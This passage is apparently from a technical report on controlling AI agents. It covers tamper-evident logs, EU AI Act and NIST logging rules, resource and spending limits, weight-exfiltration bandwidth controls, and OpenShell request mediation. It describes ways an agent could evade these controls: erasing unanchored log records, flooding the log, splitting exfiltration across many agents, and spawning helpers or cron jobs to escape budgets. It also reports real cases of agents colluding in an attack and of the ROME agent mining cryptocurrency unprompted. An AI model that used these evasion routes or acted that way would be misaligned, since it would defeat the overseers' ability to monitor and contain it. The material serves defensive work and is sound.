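*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine, stores a sequence number, the previous row's hash and the row's own hash in each row of its log. Its checking program recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break. It distinguishes between a row whose contents don't match its hash, a row whose stored previous hash doesn't match the row before it, and a gap in the numbering, which an intruder would leave by deleting a record without renumbering the later ones.

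The invented hash function would be useless in practice, because a record with the number 1,045 also gives 266. aiAuthZ and Airlock use SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different record with the same hash.

### Rebuilding the chain, and how anchoring prevents it

An intruder who controls the whole log can also hide the change by recomputing the later hashes. After changing record 2 and its hash, the intruder writes 671 as the previous hash in record 3 and computes a new hash for it: 31 × 671 + 17 × 30 = 21,311, which gives 311. Every check now passes. The hash function is public and requires no secret, so the intruder can rebuild the chain as easily as the operator built it. The intruder could also delete record 3, leaving a shorter chain that passes every check.

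Anchoring makes this tampering detectable. After writing record 3, the operator sends its hash, 756, to an outside store that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. The rebuilt chain ends in 311, and the shortened one ends in 266. Neither contains 756, so a comparison with the store reveals the tampering. Records written after the anchor remain unprotected until the next one. The operator also can't recover the original record from its hash alone.

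An operator can choose among several kinds of outside store. *aiAuthZ* suggests cloud storage that blocks changes to its files, or a transparency log, an append-only log that others can check. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes blockchain-anchored records for AI agents, also lists trusted timestamping services. It points out that an append-only log within the operator's own trust domain still requires people to trust the operator.

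Where a log should be stored depends on whom it is meant to guard against. An operator worried only about its own agent can keep the log in an account that the agent can't access. A regulator or customer who doubts the operator's honesty needs the log to be stored somewhere the operator doesn't control.

### Airlock's agent ledger

Airlock runs an agent in one confidential virtual machine and its supervisor in another, which serves all of the agent's network and file requests. A program on the supervisor's machine, the agent ledger, keeps four kinds of record:

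- **Policies:** each network or file policy that the supervisor's machine loads, with its hash, so that an investigator can match every decision to the policy in force.
- **File decisions:** requests for files and whether the policy allowed them.
- **Connections:** each new connection that the sandbox opens, with its destination.
- **Egress:** each connection that leaves the supervisor's machine, and each DNS query, which looks up the network address for a site's name.

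Keeping both of the last two allows an investigator to compare what the sandbox asked for with what actually left the device.

File requests are much more frequent than connections, so the ledger condenses reads and writes into one record for each open file, while still recording every file creation, renaming and deletion. Unpacking a large archive therefore produces a few records instead of thousands. An investigator can tell that the agent read a file, but may not be able to reconstruct the order of individual reads.

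#### Anchoring every two seconds

The ledger numbers its records, chains them with SHA-256 and groups them into windows, which last two seconds by default. It then anchors each window in Azure Confidential Ledger, an append-only service from Microsoft:

1. The ledger hashes the window's records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single value remains. This value is called a Merkle root.
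2. It sends Azure one entry containing the root, the latest hash in the chain, the range of record numbers, and labels for the sandbox and the current boot of the supervisor's machine.
3. It includes the records themselves, up to Azure's limit of 8 KiB per entry, and counts of any it had to leave out.
4. Azure returns a signed receipt, which the ledger stores beside the window.

The ledger writes a record every ten seconds even when nothing happens, so someone checking the log can tell an idle agent from a ledger that has stopped working.

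Sending the records along with the hashes preserves much of the history even if an intruder deletes the local copy. The size limit weakens this protection, because an entry has room for only about 40 records at an assumed 200 bytes each. An agent that planned to destroy the local log could perhaps hide an action by generating hundreds of trivial records just before it. Azure would then hold a hash that covers the action, but not the record of it.

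Azure accepts entries only from the holder of a private key. This shows which key was used to write an entry, but not which software held the key. The ledger therefore begins each chain with attestation evidence from the supervisor's machine, which identifies the machine's software, the key and the current boot. If an intruder copied this evidence to the start of a forged chain, the forged entries would not match it, because they would use a different key or refer to a different boot.

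#### Waiting before a connection opens

Most actions go ahead before Azure has the ledger's record of them. New HTTPS connections, the encrypted connections that most websites use, have to wait because nobody can undo a connection once it has left the device. The ledger closes the current window at once, and the connection opens only after Azure has the record.

*Airlock* measured how much its ledger slows agents by running 12 tasks six times each. Each new HTTPS connection waited 259 milliseconds on average, and a task opened an average of 14.6 connections, for a total delay of about 3.8 seconds. Recording file requests added 0.07 seconds per task. Tasks took 95.0 seconds on average with the ledger and 91.4 without it, a 4% increase. The processors that Airlock needs were not yet on sale, so these figures come from a development board that imitates them in software.

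The same protection would be impractical for files. The busiest run made 236,000 file requests. If each had waited in turn for Azure's median response time of 213 milliseconds, the run would have taken about 14 hours longer.

#### What an intruder can still erase

An agent that takes over its own virtual machine and then the supervisor's can add false entries to Azure, but it can't change the old ones. It can also erase any records from the last few seconds that the ledger has not yet anchored. These may include file accesses, DNS queries and unencrypted web requests, but not new HTTPS connections. Any record written after the takeover is unreliable, because the agent controls the software that writes it.

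The ledger should therefore preserve most of what led up to the attack. Unfortunately, the missing seconds may well include the break-in itself.

### What an intact log can leave out

A hash chain can show that nobody changed the records in it, but not that the records cover everything that happened. Suppose an operator sends the sandbox's traffic through a logging proxy but forgets to close a second network route, and the agent uploads a file through that route. The proxy never records the upload or assigns it a number, so every hash matches and the numbering has no gap. An auditor might wrongly conclude that nothing left the sandbox.

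*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident records of agents' actions, protects events once they reach the recorder but explicitly does not aim to guarantee that every event reaches it. To get a complete log, an operator has to meet Anderson's second requirement for a reference monitor, that every request passes through the monitor.

Airlock comes close to this for files and networks, since the agent's machine has no other usable storage or network device. Still, its log leaves out a good deal:

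- It has no record of computation inside the agent's machine, or of repeated reads that the guest kernel answers from its own memory.
- Its network records show when a connection opened and closed, not what the agent sent.
- It doesn't record incoming traffic. An investigator who suspects that a web page contained hidden instructions would need a copy of the page from elsewhere, such as the record of the model's session.

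Operators can look for gaps in the logs by comparing independent measurements. If the hypervisor counts five gigabytes leaving the sandbox and the proxy's log accounts for only two, some traffic is bypassing the proxy. They can also take a few harmless actions in the sandbox, such as opening a test file, and confirm that each appears in the log.

The operator also has to decide what happens when the log stops working. Airlock opens a new HTTPS connection only after the connection's record is in the remote ledger, so a ledger outage would presumably block new connections but not file access. This prevents unrecorded connections but makes the agent depend on another service. Letting the agent continue during an outage would leave a gap in the log.

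### Storage, retention and personal data

Short records are cheap to store. If Airlock's ledger had written a separate 200-byte record for each of the 236,000 file requests in its busiest run, it would have produced about 47 MB of records. A thousand such runs a day would produce about 8.6 terabytes in six months, which is manageable for a company that can afford to run AI agents on that scale. Copies of prompts, files and web pages take up much more space, and people must also be able to search them after an incident.

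Privacy is usually a harder problem. The law may later require the operator to erase personal details from the log, but deleting a record from a hash chain looks the same as tampering.

*aiAuthZ* allows sensitive contents to be deleted without breaking the hash chain. Each row contains an encrypted copy of the contents, but its hash covers only the system's decision and a digest of the contents (a hash of the contents alone). When the retention period ends, the system clears the encrypted copy, marks the row as redacted and adds a record of the redaction to the chain. The hashes still match, and the row still proves that the system made a particular decision.

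If the erased contents were easy to guess, someone could recover them from the remaining digest. For example, they could hash every possible phone number and look for a match. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random value to the contents before computing the digest, and erasing that value along with the contents.

*Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts contents by default and lets the operator disclose individual events. Merkle roots make this practical. Each root is a single hash, made by hashing records in pairs and then hashing the results in pairs until one remains. For a group of 1,024 records, this takes ten rounds, so an auditor can check one record against the root with ten other hashes, without reading the other 1,023 records.

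Outside stores make erasure more difficult, since nobody can remove an entry from them. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* therefore recommends keeping sensitive data off a blockchain and anchoring only hashes there. Airlock sends many of its records to Azure in full. These records contain file requests and network destinations rather than file contents, but a file name like `jane-smith-diagnosis.pdf` reveals personal information by itself. Sending full records preserves more evidence after an attack but makes such details hard to erase.

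### What the EU AI Act and NIST require

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires systems classified as high-risk to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At a minimum, those logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The article doesn't require hash chains or any other protection against alteration.

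The general wording of Article 12 of the EU AI Act leaves room for disagreement about what to log. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible or how people exercised oversight. Investigators could reasonably need records of both, but Article 12 does not expressly require them.

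Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control. Providers are the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market under their own name. They must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both articles allow exceptions under other laws, particularly data protection law.

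The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the wording of these three articles unchanged but postponed the dates on which they apply:

| High-risk systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit checks and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

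Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a legal note from November, stresses that these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

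The regulation also allows the European Commission to limit some duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for Annex I products for which other EU laws provide equal protection. The EU's AI Office can order companies it supervises to keep any data it needs to check their compliance.

These duties don't cover every AI agent. An agent that screens job applicants would generally fall under Annex III, but an agent that writes a company's software would not be high-risk merely because it can run commands. Its operator may need to find another standard to follow.

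*SP 800-53, Rev. 5*, a widely used catalogue of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers log protection in control AU-9. According to The Art of Service's *AU-9 Protection of Audit Information*, an organisation must protect its logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and alert designated people if it detects any of these.

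AU-9 applies to systems in all three of NIST's security categories (low, moderate and high). According to STIGViewer, the information AU-9 protects includes log settings. An agent that could switch off logging would therefore be a problem under AU-9 even if it couldn't edit existing records.

For systems in the high category, Open Security Architecture lists two further requirements. The organisation must protect the integrity of its logs with cryptography, and a hash chain can help with this. It must also store the logs on a physically different system or component from the one they describe. STIGViewer's *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components* explains that this separation helps prevent an intruder who takes over the first system from getting the logs too.

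NIST also offers the option of writing logs to hardware that can't overwrite them. A recordable disc qualifies, according to myctrl.tools, but a USB drive with a write-protection switch does not, because someone can turn the protection off.

A second virtual machine on the same computer would not meet the requirement for physical separation, however well the processor isolates it. In Airlock, the supervisor's virtual machine runs on the same computer as the agent's, so its local log would not meet the requirement. The copies in Azure would count as separate storage, but only for the records that fit in each entry.

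## Limiting computing power, memory, bandwidth and spending

A limit can stop an agent from filling a disk or spending $10,000 overnight, whereas a log can only help an investigator work out how it happened. Operators usually set limits because many workloads share a machine and any of them may contain a bug. The same limits also restrict a misbehaving agent, provided the agent can't change them.

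When a workload reaches a limit, the operator's software can slow it down, refuse its next request or kill it:

| Resource | Typical limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | Microseconds of use per period | Workload slows down |
| Memory | Bytes, with a soft and a hard limit | Slows at the soft limit; kernel may kill processes at the hard one |
| Processes | Number running at once | Kernel refuses to start more |
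| Disk traffic | Bytes or operations per second | Reads and writes wait |
| Disk space | Size of the virtual disk, or a quota | Writes fail |
| GPU | Number of GPUs, or a share of one | New jobs wait or fail |
| Network traffic | Bytes per second | Data waits, or the limiter discards it |
| Model tokens | Tokens per request, minute or task | Output stops, or the server refuses requests |
| Money | Dollars per task, user or month | Software refuses further paid requests |
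| Running time | Deadline | Operator kills the workload |

### Processor time

Linux enforces several of these limits with control groups, or cgroups. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's official documentation, describes them as a tree to which every process on the machine belongs. An administrator sets limits by writing numbers to each group's files. A new process starts in the same group as the process that created it, so an installation script and everything it launches count towards the agent's limits. A group inside another can have tighter limits, but it cannot exceed those of the outer group. The workload must not have permission to write to the files that hold its limits.

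The file `cpu.max` limits processor time with a quota and a period, both in microseconds. With the setting `200000 100000`, a group may use 200,000 microseconds of processor time in every 100,000 microseconds of real time, as much as two processors can supply. If the agent runs a program with four busy threads on four processors, the threads use up the quota in the first half of each period and wait during the second half. The program takes about twice as long but otherwise works normally.

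An administrator can also give groups weights, which matter only when the groups compete for resources. When both are busy, a group with weight 100 gets a quarter of the processor time and a group with weight 300 gets the rest. If one group is idle, the other can use all of the processor time, so weights don't cap what a group consumes.

The quota doesn't cover processes with real-time priority, which Linux runs ahead of ordinary ones. The operator has to prevent the workload from giving itself that priority.

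A hypervisor can limit processor time by giving a virtual machine a fixed number of virtual processors. A guest with two can't use more than two physical processors' worth of time, however many threads it starts. Some hypervisors can also cap a guest at a fraction of a processor. Under KVM, each virtual processor is a thread on the host, so the operator can put those threads in a cgroup and apply the same kind of quota, which a workload couldn't change even if it took over the guest kernel.

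### Memory, processes and disk

Slowing a program down doesn't free the memory it already holds, so cgroups have two memory limits. If a group exceeds `memory.high`, the kernel slows its processes and tries to recover memory from them, for example by dropping copies of files that it can read again from disk. Heo recommends this as the main control because it gives the operator's software time to grant more memory or end the job. If a group reaches the hard limit, `memory.max`, and the kernel can't recover enough memory, the out-of-memory killer ends a process in the group. This can leave the rest of the program half working, so the operator can set the kernel to kill the whole group together.

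A program can also overwhelm a machine by starting copies of itself, each of which starts more copies. Such a "fork bomb" may use up all the processes the machine allows before it reaches a memory limit. The file `pids.max` caps the number of processes in a group, counting each thread separately. Once the group reaches the cap, any attempt to start another process fails with an error, while existing processes continue.

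For disks, `io.max` caps the bytes or operations per second and delays anything above the cap. It doesn't limit how much a workload stores. At 2 megabytes a second, an agent could still write about 173 gigabytes in a day, so the operator also needs a fixed-size virtual disk or a storage quota.

The kernel doesn't always charge a group for the resources it uses. Programs usually write to memory first, and the kernel copies the data to disk later. Linux can charge these delayed writes to the right group on five file systems, including the common ext4. On others it charges them to the root of the tree, where the workload's limit doesn't apply. If two groups use the same memory, the kernel's choice of which to charge is unpredictable.

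### GPUs

A CPU quota does little to limit GPU use, because a program can keep a GPU busy while using very little CPU time. The simplest GPU limit is a cap on the number of GPUs that a cluster's scheduler assigns to a project. When the project is using its full quota, its next job fails or waits. A quota in GPU-hours also limits how long jobs run. For example, a job on eight GPUs uses up a quota of 80 GPU-hours in ten hours.

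When guests share a GPU, the effect of reaching a limit depends on how they share it. If a guest has a fixed partition, any request for more memory than the partition has will fail. If a guest takes turns with others, it runs more slowly when they are busy.

### Bandwidth and the token bucket

A network limit has to allow short bursts, because an agent that installs a package may transfer a lot of data for a few seconds and then almost none for minutes. The usual mechanism is a token bucket. Firecracker, for example, has token buckets for each microVM's network and disk traffic. These tokens are permits to send data, not the tokens that a language model reads and writes.

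The bucket gains r tokens a second and can hold at most B. Each byte that passes uses up one token. If the bucket is empty, the data waits for new tokens, or the limiter discards it. In any period of length t, the amount that can pass is at most

B + rt,

because the bucket starts the period with no more than B tokens and gains no more than rt.

Suppose r is 1 megabyte a second and B is 100 megabytes. An agent that has been idle can send 100 megabytes at once, but over any hour it can send at most 100 + 3,600 = 3,700 megabytes. Over longer periods, the burst is a negligible share of the total.

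A cruder limiter might allow 60 megabytes in each clock minute and reset its count when the next minute starts. An agent could then send 60 megabytes in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next, or 120 megabytes in two seconds. A token bucket with the same average rate and a burst of 60 megabytes would allow only 62 megabytes in that time.

### Model tokens, money and running time

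The inference server counts the tokens that a model reads and writes, so the operator can cap them for each request, minute or task. A cap on each request does little to limit a long run. Many harnesses resend the whole conversation at every step, so the total grows much faster than the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of 100 steps reads

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5.05 million tokens,

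and a run of 200 steps reads 20.1 million. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, but an operator still needs a limit on the task as a whole.

A money budget can cover models, rented machines and paid services together, but it is easy to get wrong when agents work in parallel. Suppose a task's agents have spent $95 of its $100 budget. Ten agents check the balance at the same moment, find $5 left, and each start a request that costs $5. The task ends up costing $145.

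To prevent this, the operator's software has to keep one central balance, deduct the maximum cost of a request before the request starts, and add back whatever the request doesn't use. It shouldn't rely on the cloud provider's bill, since charges can appear hours after the use that caused them.

A deadline is a blunt limit, but it covers cases that the others miss. A program waiting for a reply uses almost no processor time or money, yet it still holds its memory, credentials and network access. The timer has to run outside the workload, which could otherwise reset it.

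### What coding agents consume

To choose sensible limits, an operator needs to know what agents normally use. For *AgentCgroup* (2026), Zheng, Yang and colleagues measured 144 runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on software problems from a public benchmark. The agent used GLM-4.7-Flash on a local GPU in 111 runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 on Anthropic's servers in the other 33. Each run had its own container without resource limits, and the researchers recorded processor and memory use every second.

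The agents used little processor time, on average 13% of one processor with Haiku and 8% with GLM. Memory was the tighter constraint. The agent's own program held about 185 MB throughout, and commands such as tests and installations raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, typically for a second or two. In the most extreme run, memory use peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times its average of 264 MB. In ordinary cloud workloads, the peak is one to three times the average.

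If an operator reserved 2 to 4 GB of memory for each agent's peak use, a machine with 128 GB could hold only 32 to 64 agents, which would use less than 36% of its 24 processors.

Usage was also hard to predict. The same task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds in three runs, and the agent produced a different solution each time. Across tasks, peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB and was almost unrelated to the length of the conversation. It depended mostly on which commands the agent ran. For example, the most demanding 5% of test commands in the Haiku runs raised memory by at least 518 MB, while commands for the version-control program Git raised it by 13.5 MB on average.

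Agents also tend to repeat failed work. In 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and in one run it did so 56 times. Some of these repetitions left up to 502 MB of memory in use. Later attempts may therefore be killed for exceeding a memory cap that was high enough for the first.

These figures cover one agent program and one set of coding tasks. An agent that trains models or analyses large datasets would need very different limits.

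### Slowing agents down instead of killing them

A single memory cap for the whole container works badly when use is this uneven. A cap set at the peak of the most extreme run would have left more than 90% of the reserved memory idle on average. A cap near the average would have killed the agent during ordinary work.

Restarting is also slow. Starting the container and the agent took between 31% and 48% of total task time, and a restarted agent may try a different solution. Zheng and colleagues add that a killed agent loses its conversation with the model, which applies when the harness runs inside the container, as it did in their tests. The conversation would survive in Anthropic's design, which keeps the harness and session log outside the sandbox.

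Monitoring programs outside the kernel can take tens of milliseconds to react to a memory shortage. At the fastest growth the researchers measured, about 3 GB a second, an agent's memory would grow by 150 MB in 50 milliseconds. They therefore built a system, also called AgentCgroup, that reacts inside the kernel with eBPF programs. It works as follows:

1. A wrapper puts each shell command in its own temporary cgroup, inside the agent's group.
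2. Before running a command, the agent can declare whether it expects to need a lot of memory or a little, and the wrapper sets the command's soft limit to match.
3. When memory runs short, the kernel slows low-priority commands and, if necessary, freezes them.
4. If a command still fails for lack of memory, the agent receives a message with the peak usage and a suggestion to try something smaller.

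An agent could exaggerate its needs in the second step, but the limit on its whole group would still apply.

To test AgentCgroup, the researchers replayed recordings of three agent processes' memory use at 50 times the original speed. Together the processes needed up to 1,233 MB, but only 1,100 MB was available. The kernel killed one of them when they ran without AgentCgroup, whereas all three finished with it, and the high-priority process took only 2.8% longer.

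The result supports slowing agents down before killing them, but the test was tiny. One process accounts for the whole improvement in survival from 66% to 100%. Replayed recordings also can't respond to a delay as a live agent might, for example by starting the same command again. The prototype depends on kernel changes that Linux developers were still reviewing at the time.

### Why limits on each agent are not enough

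Suppose an operator limits each agent to 1 megabyte a second of outgoing traffic, and someone tries to steal a 1-terabyte file. Sending it through one agent takes about 11.6 days, which gives the operator a good chance of noticing. But 1,000 agents that each send a different part of the file can finish in about 17 minutes without any of them exceeding its limit.

The thief might be a person with many accounts or an agent that starts other agents. Agents can also work together without the operator arranging it, as OpenAI's agents did in their July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

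The operator therefore has to limit each owner, each project and the total as well. With the invented limits below, every transfer has to satisfy all four:

| Limit applies to | Outgoing traffic | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 MB a second | 11.6 days |
| All of one owner's agents | 5 MB a second | 2.3 days |
| All agents in one project | 20 MB a second | 13.9 hours |
| The whole system | 100 MB a second | 2.8 hours |

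The limit on the total is the hardest to keep low, because it has to be high enough for all legitimate traffic at the busiest time of day.

#### Agents that start other agents

An agent can get around a spending limit if each helper it starts gets a new budget. If an agent with $10 to spend can start ten helpers with $10 each, together they can spend $110. If every helper can start ten more, total spending has no limit. The operator can prevent this by charging each helper's spending to the agent that started it, so that they all share the original $10.

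Cgroups apply this rule to processes on one machine, but only if the processes stay in the agent's part of the tree. If an outside service starts a process for the agent, that process normally belongs to the service's group. On a developer's own computer, for example, a script that the agent schedules with `cron` runs in `cron`'s group, so the agent's limits don't apply to it. If `cron` runs inside the agent's container, the container's limits still apply to the script.

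An agent that can request a new machine from an orchestrator or a cloud provider could escape in the same way, because the first machine's cgroups have no effect on the second. The orchestrator has to identify the owner behind each request and check the owner's remaining quota before starting anything. It should refuse any request it can't attribute to an owner.

#### Sharing a total

Individual limits can safely add up to more than the total available if agents rarely reach their peaks together. When they do, the kernel may slow or kill an agent that is within its own limit. The operator should also reserve some capacity for the management layer. Otherwise, agents that flood the network or the processors could delay the command to stop them.

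### Using bandwidth limits to protect model weights

AI developers have a particular reason to limit total outbound bandwidth. A model's weights are among their largest and most valuable files, and a limit makes large files slow to copy out. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* described "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. The controls were part of stricter safeguards that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4.

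If data can leave only slowly, stealing the weights takes a long time, and a thief who tries to go faster creates unusual traffic that security systems can detect and block. Anthropic hoped eventually to lower the limits enough that even a thief who had broken into much of its other infrastructure would find it very difficult to remove the weights undetected. To set the limits, it also had to find out what data was leaving its systems, which it said helped it detect and respond to attacks.

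The token-bucket formula shows how low such a limit must be. If the weights take up S bytes and the operator may need time t to notice a theft, the limit has to satisfy

B + rt < S.

If the weights total 1 terabyte, a transfer takes a week to notice and the burst allowance is small, the outbound rate limit r must be below about 1.65 megabytes a second for the whole environment to prevent a full copy from leaving before anyone notices.

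A single inference server can work within that limit because text takes up little space. If each model token is about 4 bytes of text, a server that produces 10,000 tokens a second sends out only 40 kilobytes a second. At that rate, a terabyte would take 289 days to send. But 1,000 such servers send 40 megabytes a second in normal operation, enough to send a terabyte in about seven hours. The operator of a large service therefore also has to check that the outgoing data is model output and not pieces of the weights.

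Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as updated in October 2026, describes early work that might help with this. The company has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of model weights, and has studied what it would take to disconnect systems from outside networks entirely. It plans to run inference in isolated environments soon.

The roadmap doesn't mention the bandwidth controls, so it doesn't show whether they are still in use or how strict they have become. In it, Anthropic does promise protections at least as rigorous as those in place in February 2026. Anthropic may have left the controls out deliberately, since it removes details that could help attackers from the public version.

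Bandwidth limits protect model weights only because the weights are large. A thief could send out a compressed copy faster, and a password or a short description of a secret training method would fit within any practical limit.

### Finding use that nobody can explain

An operator has to measure resource use to enforce a limit, and the same measurements can also reveal misbehaviour. The clearest sign is use that no assigned job explains, such as a GPU drawing full power when the scheduler has given it no work.

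It is harder to tell whether a legitimate job is using too many resources. Zheng and colleagues timed three runs of the same task, and the slowest took 55% longer than the middle one only because the agent worked differently. An alarm set to go off whenever a run took 50% longer than usual would have flagged that run.

The timing of the use may be more informative. With Haiku, 98.5% of the large memory bursts occurred during tool calls, although tool calls took up only 28.5% of the time. Heavy use while the agent is waiting for the model could therefore be worth checking. But with GLM, only 67% of the bursts occurred during tool calls, and a coding agent may have good reason to leave a web server or a long test running in the background.

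#### Alibaba's ROME agent

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on the training of Alibaba's ROME model, reports that the agent diverted some of its training GPUs to cryptocurrency mining without being instructed to. This happened during reinforcement learning, not in deployment.

Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall first alerted the researchers early one morning, when it flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including cryptomining-like traffic and attempts to reach internal systems. The researchers initially suspected a faulty network rule or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred irregularly over several training runs, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with system measurements and training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs showed that it had started the commands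 responsible.

The paper doesn't attribute the discovery to GPU accounting, and it gives no figure for the computing time lost. Miners normally have to send their results over the network to be paid, and a firewall can detect that traffic. A program that used the GPUs for its own purposes and kept the results on a local disk might not have triggered any alarm.

GPU accounting could in principle have detected both, but ROME's training system would have made this difficult. It switches GPUs between running the agent and updating the model, and some GPUs are underused while the last few attempts at a task finish. The operator would have needed to know what each GPU was supposed to be doing at the time in order to recognise the mining.

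### What limits cost and what they cannot prevent

Limits strict enough to restrain a misbehaving agent will sometimes stop one that is working properly. A deadline of 300 seconds would have cut off one of those three runs of the same task and let the other two finish. The interruption can also do damage, for example if the agent is halfway through moving customer records between databases.

An operator can reduce these problems by warning the agent as it approaches a limit, so it can save its work, and by letting a person extend the budget. But people who approve dozens of extensions a day may stop looking closely, as reviewers do after many false alarms.

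Attackers can also exploit a limit. They might hide instructions on a web page that make an agent work on a pointless task until it has spent the whole project's budget, which would stop every agent in the project. A separate limit for each agent would contain the damage.

Even well-chosen limits don't cap harm, because a damaging action can use very few resources. Deleting a database may take one short command. A 40-character access key is about 40 bytes, which can be sent in 40 microseconds at 1 megabyte a second. Limits work best against misuse that needs a lot of some resource, such as stealing model weights, mining cryptocurrency or secretly training another model. To prevent damaging actions that use few resources, the operator has to control which destinations the agent can reach and which commands it can run.

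## Checking actions before they take effect, and stopping the system

The usual way to control what an agent can reach is mediation. The agent runs in a sandbox with no direct path to the network, stored files or credentials. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks each request against the operator's rules, carries out the approved requests itself and returns the results. A program in the sandbox that ignores the supervisor can't reach any of these resources.

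### One request through OpenShell

OpenShell is an open-source program that runs AI agents in sandboxes. NVIDIA (2026) presented it in September as part of its Open Agent Safety Platform, after several AI developers reported that agents had broken out of test environments. According to *Airlock*, OpenShell gives each sandbox its own supervisor, which runs separately, for example in another container. A barrier around the sandbox blocks every network path except the channel to the supervisor. Inside the sandbox, a small process called the broker starts the agent, intercepts its attempts to open connections and forwards them.

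Suppose an operator wants an agent to read bug reports on GitHub but not to post anything. NVIDIA's *Providers* explains how OpenShell handles the access key, and other pages of its documentation describe the checks:

1. The operator gives the real GitHub key to OpenShell. The agent's environment contains only a placeholder, a string that is useless anywhere else.
2. The agent asks GitHub for a list of bug reports and puts the placeholder where the key belongs.
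3. The supervisor checks the destination and the program making the connection. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, both must match the same entry in the policy. It also compares the program's file with a hash from its first use, so the agent can't swap in a different program under the same name.
4. The supervisor decrypts the request and reads the method. GET, which fetches data, is on the list of permitted methods.
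5. It replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request to GitHub.
6. It records the decision and passes GitHub's reply to the agent.

In an example from NVIDIA's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy*, a program in the sandbox tries to create a bug report with a POST request. The supervisor refuses the request and returns an error that names the policy, and the log records the request's method and exact path.

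As with Anthropic's vault, the agent can still misuse the access that the key provides. It might also obtain the key itself. *Airlock* points out that some services repeat a request's headers in their replies, and OpenShell does not alter replies, so the agent would receive the real key.

OpenShell rejects a request if it finds a placeholder that it can't replace. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes two more permissive defaults. Rules about methods and paths start in "audit" mode, which logs violations but lets them through. NVIDIA recommends this mode for testing a policy before enforcing it. If an operator forgot to switch to enforcement, OpenShell would still block unlisted destinations, but it would let the "oops" report through to GitHub. The other default applies when the host's kernel lacks Landlock, the Linux feature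 that restricts access to files. In that case, the sandbox starts without those restrictions and raises a warning.

### Lists of permitted and forbidden destinations

By default, OpenShell blocks every destination that the operator hasn't listed. An operator could instead allow everything except a list of forbidden sites. Either list will have omissions, but they are easier to notice in a list of permitted sites, because a missing package index makes an installation fail. If a file-sharing site is missing from the forbidden list, the agent can upload files there without causing an error. An attacker can also register a new site that the forbidden list doesn't include yet.

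To write a list of permitted actions, the operator must know what the agent needs. This is as difficult for system calls as it was for AWS's Lambda. OpenShell therefore blocks 21 calls outright, mostly ones that help a program escape or interfere with other programs, restricts some more, and allows the rest. Forbidding commands by name is even weaker, because an agent that can't run the delete command can delete the same files with a short Python script.

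NVIDIA warns that each destination on a permitted list is also a possible route for stolen data. An agent allowed to reach GitHub, for example, could send data to an attacker's project as well as to the operator's. Restricting the agent to GET requests helps, but they can still carry a secret in the URL. The operator can limit this further by permitting only certain paths on the site.

Lists of permitted destinations also tend to grow. When an agent tries to connect to an unlisted destination, OpenShell blocks the connection and shows the request to the operator. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Salesforce has connected OpenShell to Slack so people can approve requests for more permissions there. An approved destination stays on the list until somebody destroys the sandbox, so approving one download also allows later connections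 to the same destination.

### What a checker can enforce in principle

Some rules are impossible for any supervisor of this kind to enforce, however well it is built. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules these are for mechanisms, such as reference monitors and firewalls, that watch a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break a rule. Such a mechanism can use only the steps so far, because it has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done with different data.

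"No network traffic after reading the secret file" is enforceable. The monitor has to remember only whether the program has read the file:

| Next step | File already read? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Send a web request | No | Allow |
| Read the secret file | No | Allow, and remember it |
| Write a report to disk | Yes | Allow |
| Send a web request | Yes | Stop the program |

Every run that breaks this rule does so at a definite step, and nothing the program does afterwards can repair it. Rules of this kind are called safety properties. In symbols, let σ be a run that breaks the rule, and σ[..i] its first i steps. The rule is a safety property if, for every such σ, there is some i for which

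σ[..i] followed by τ breaks the rule, whatever the continuation τ.

Schneider proved that a monitor of this type can enforce only safety properties.

A monitor cannot enforce the rule "the task eventually finishes" by stopping the agent. An agent that has worked for three days without success might still finish on its next step, so the monitor can never detect a violation, and stopping the agent would guarantee that the task never finishes. The operator can instead enforce "no run takes more than 10,000 steps", which caps the cost but doesn't ensure that the task finishes.

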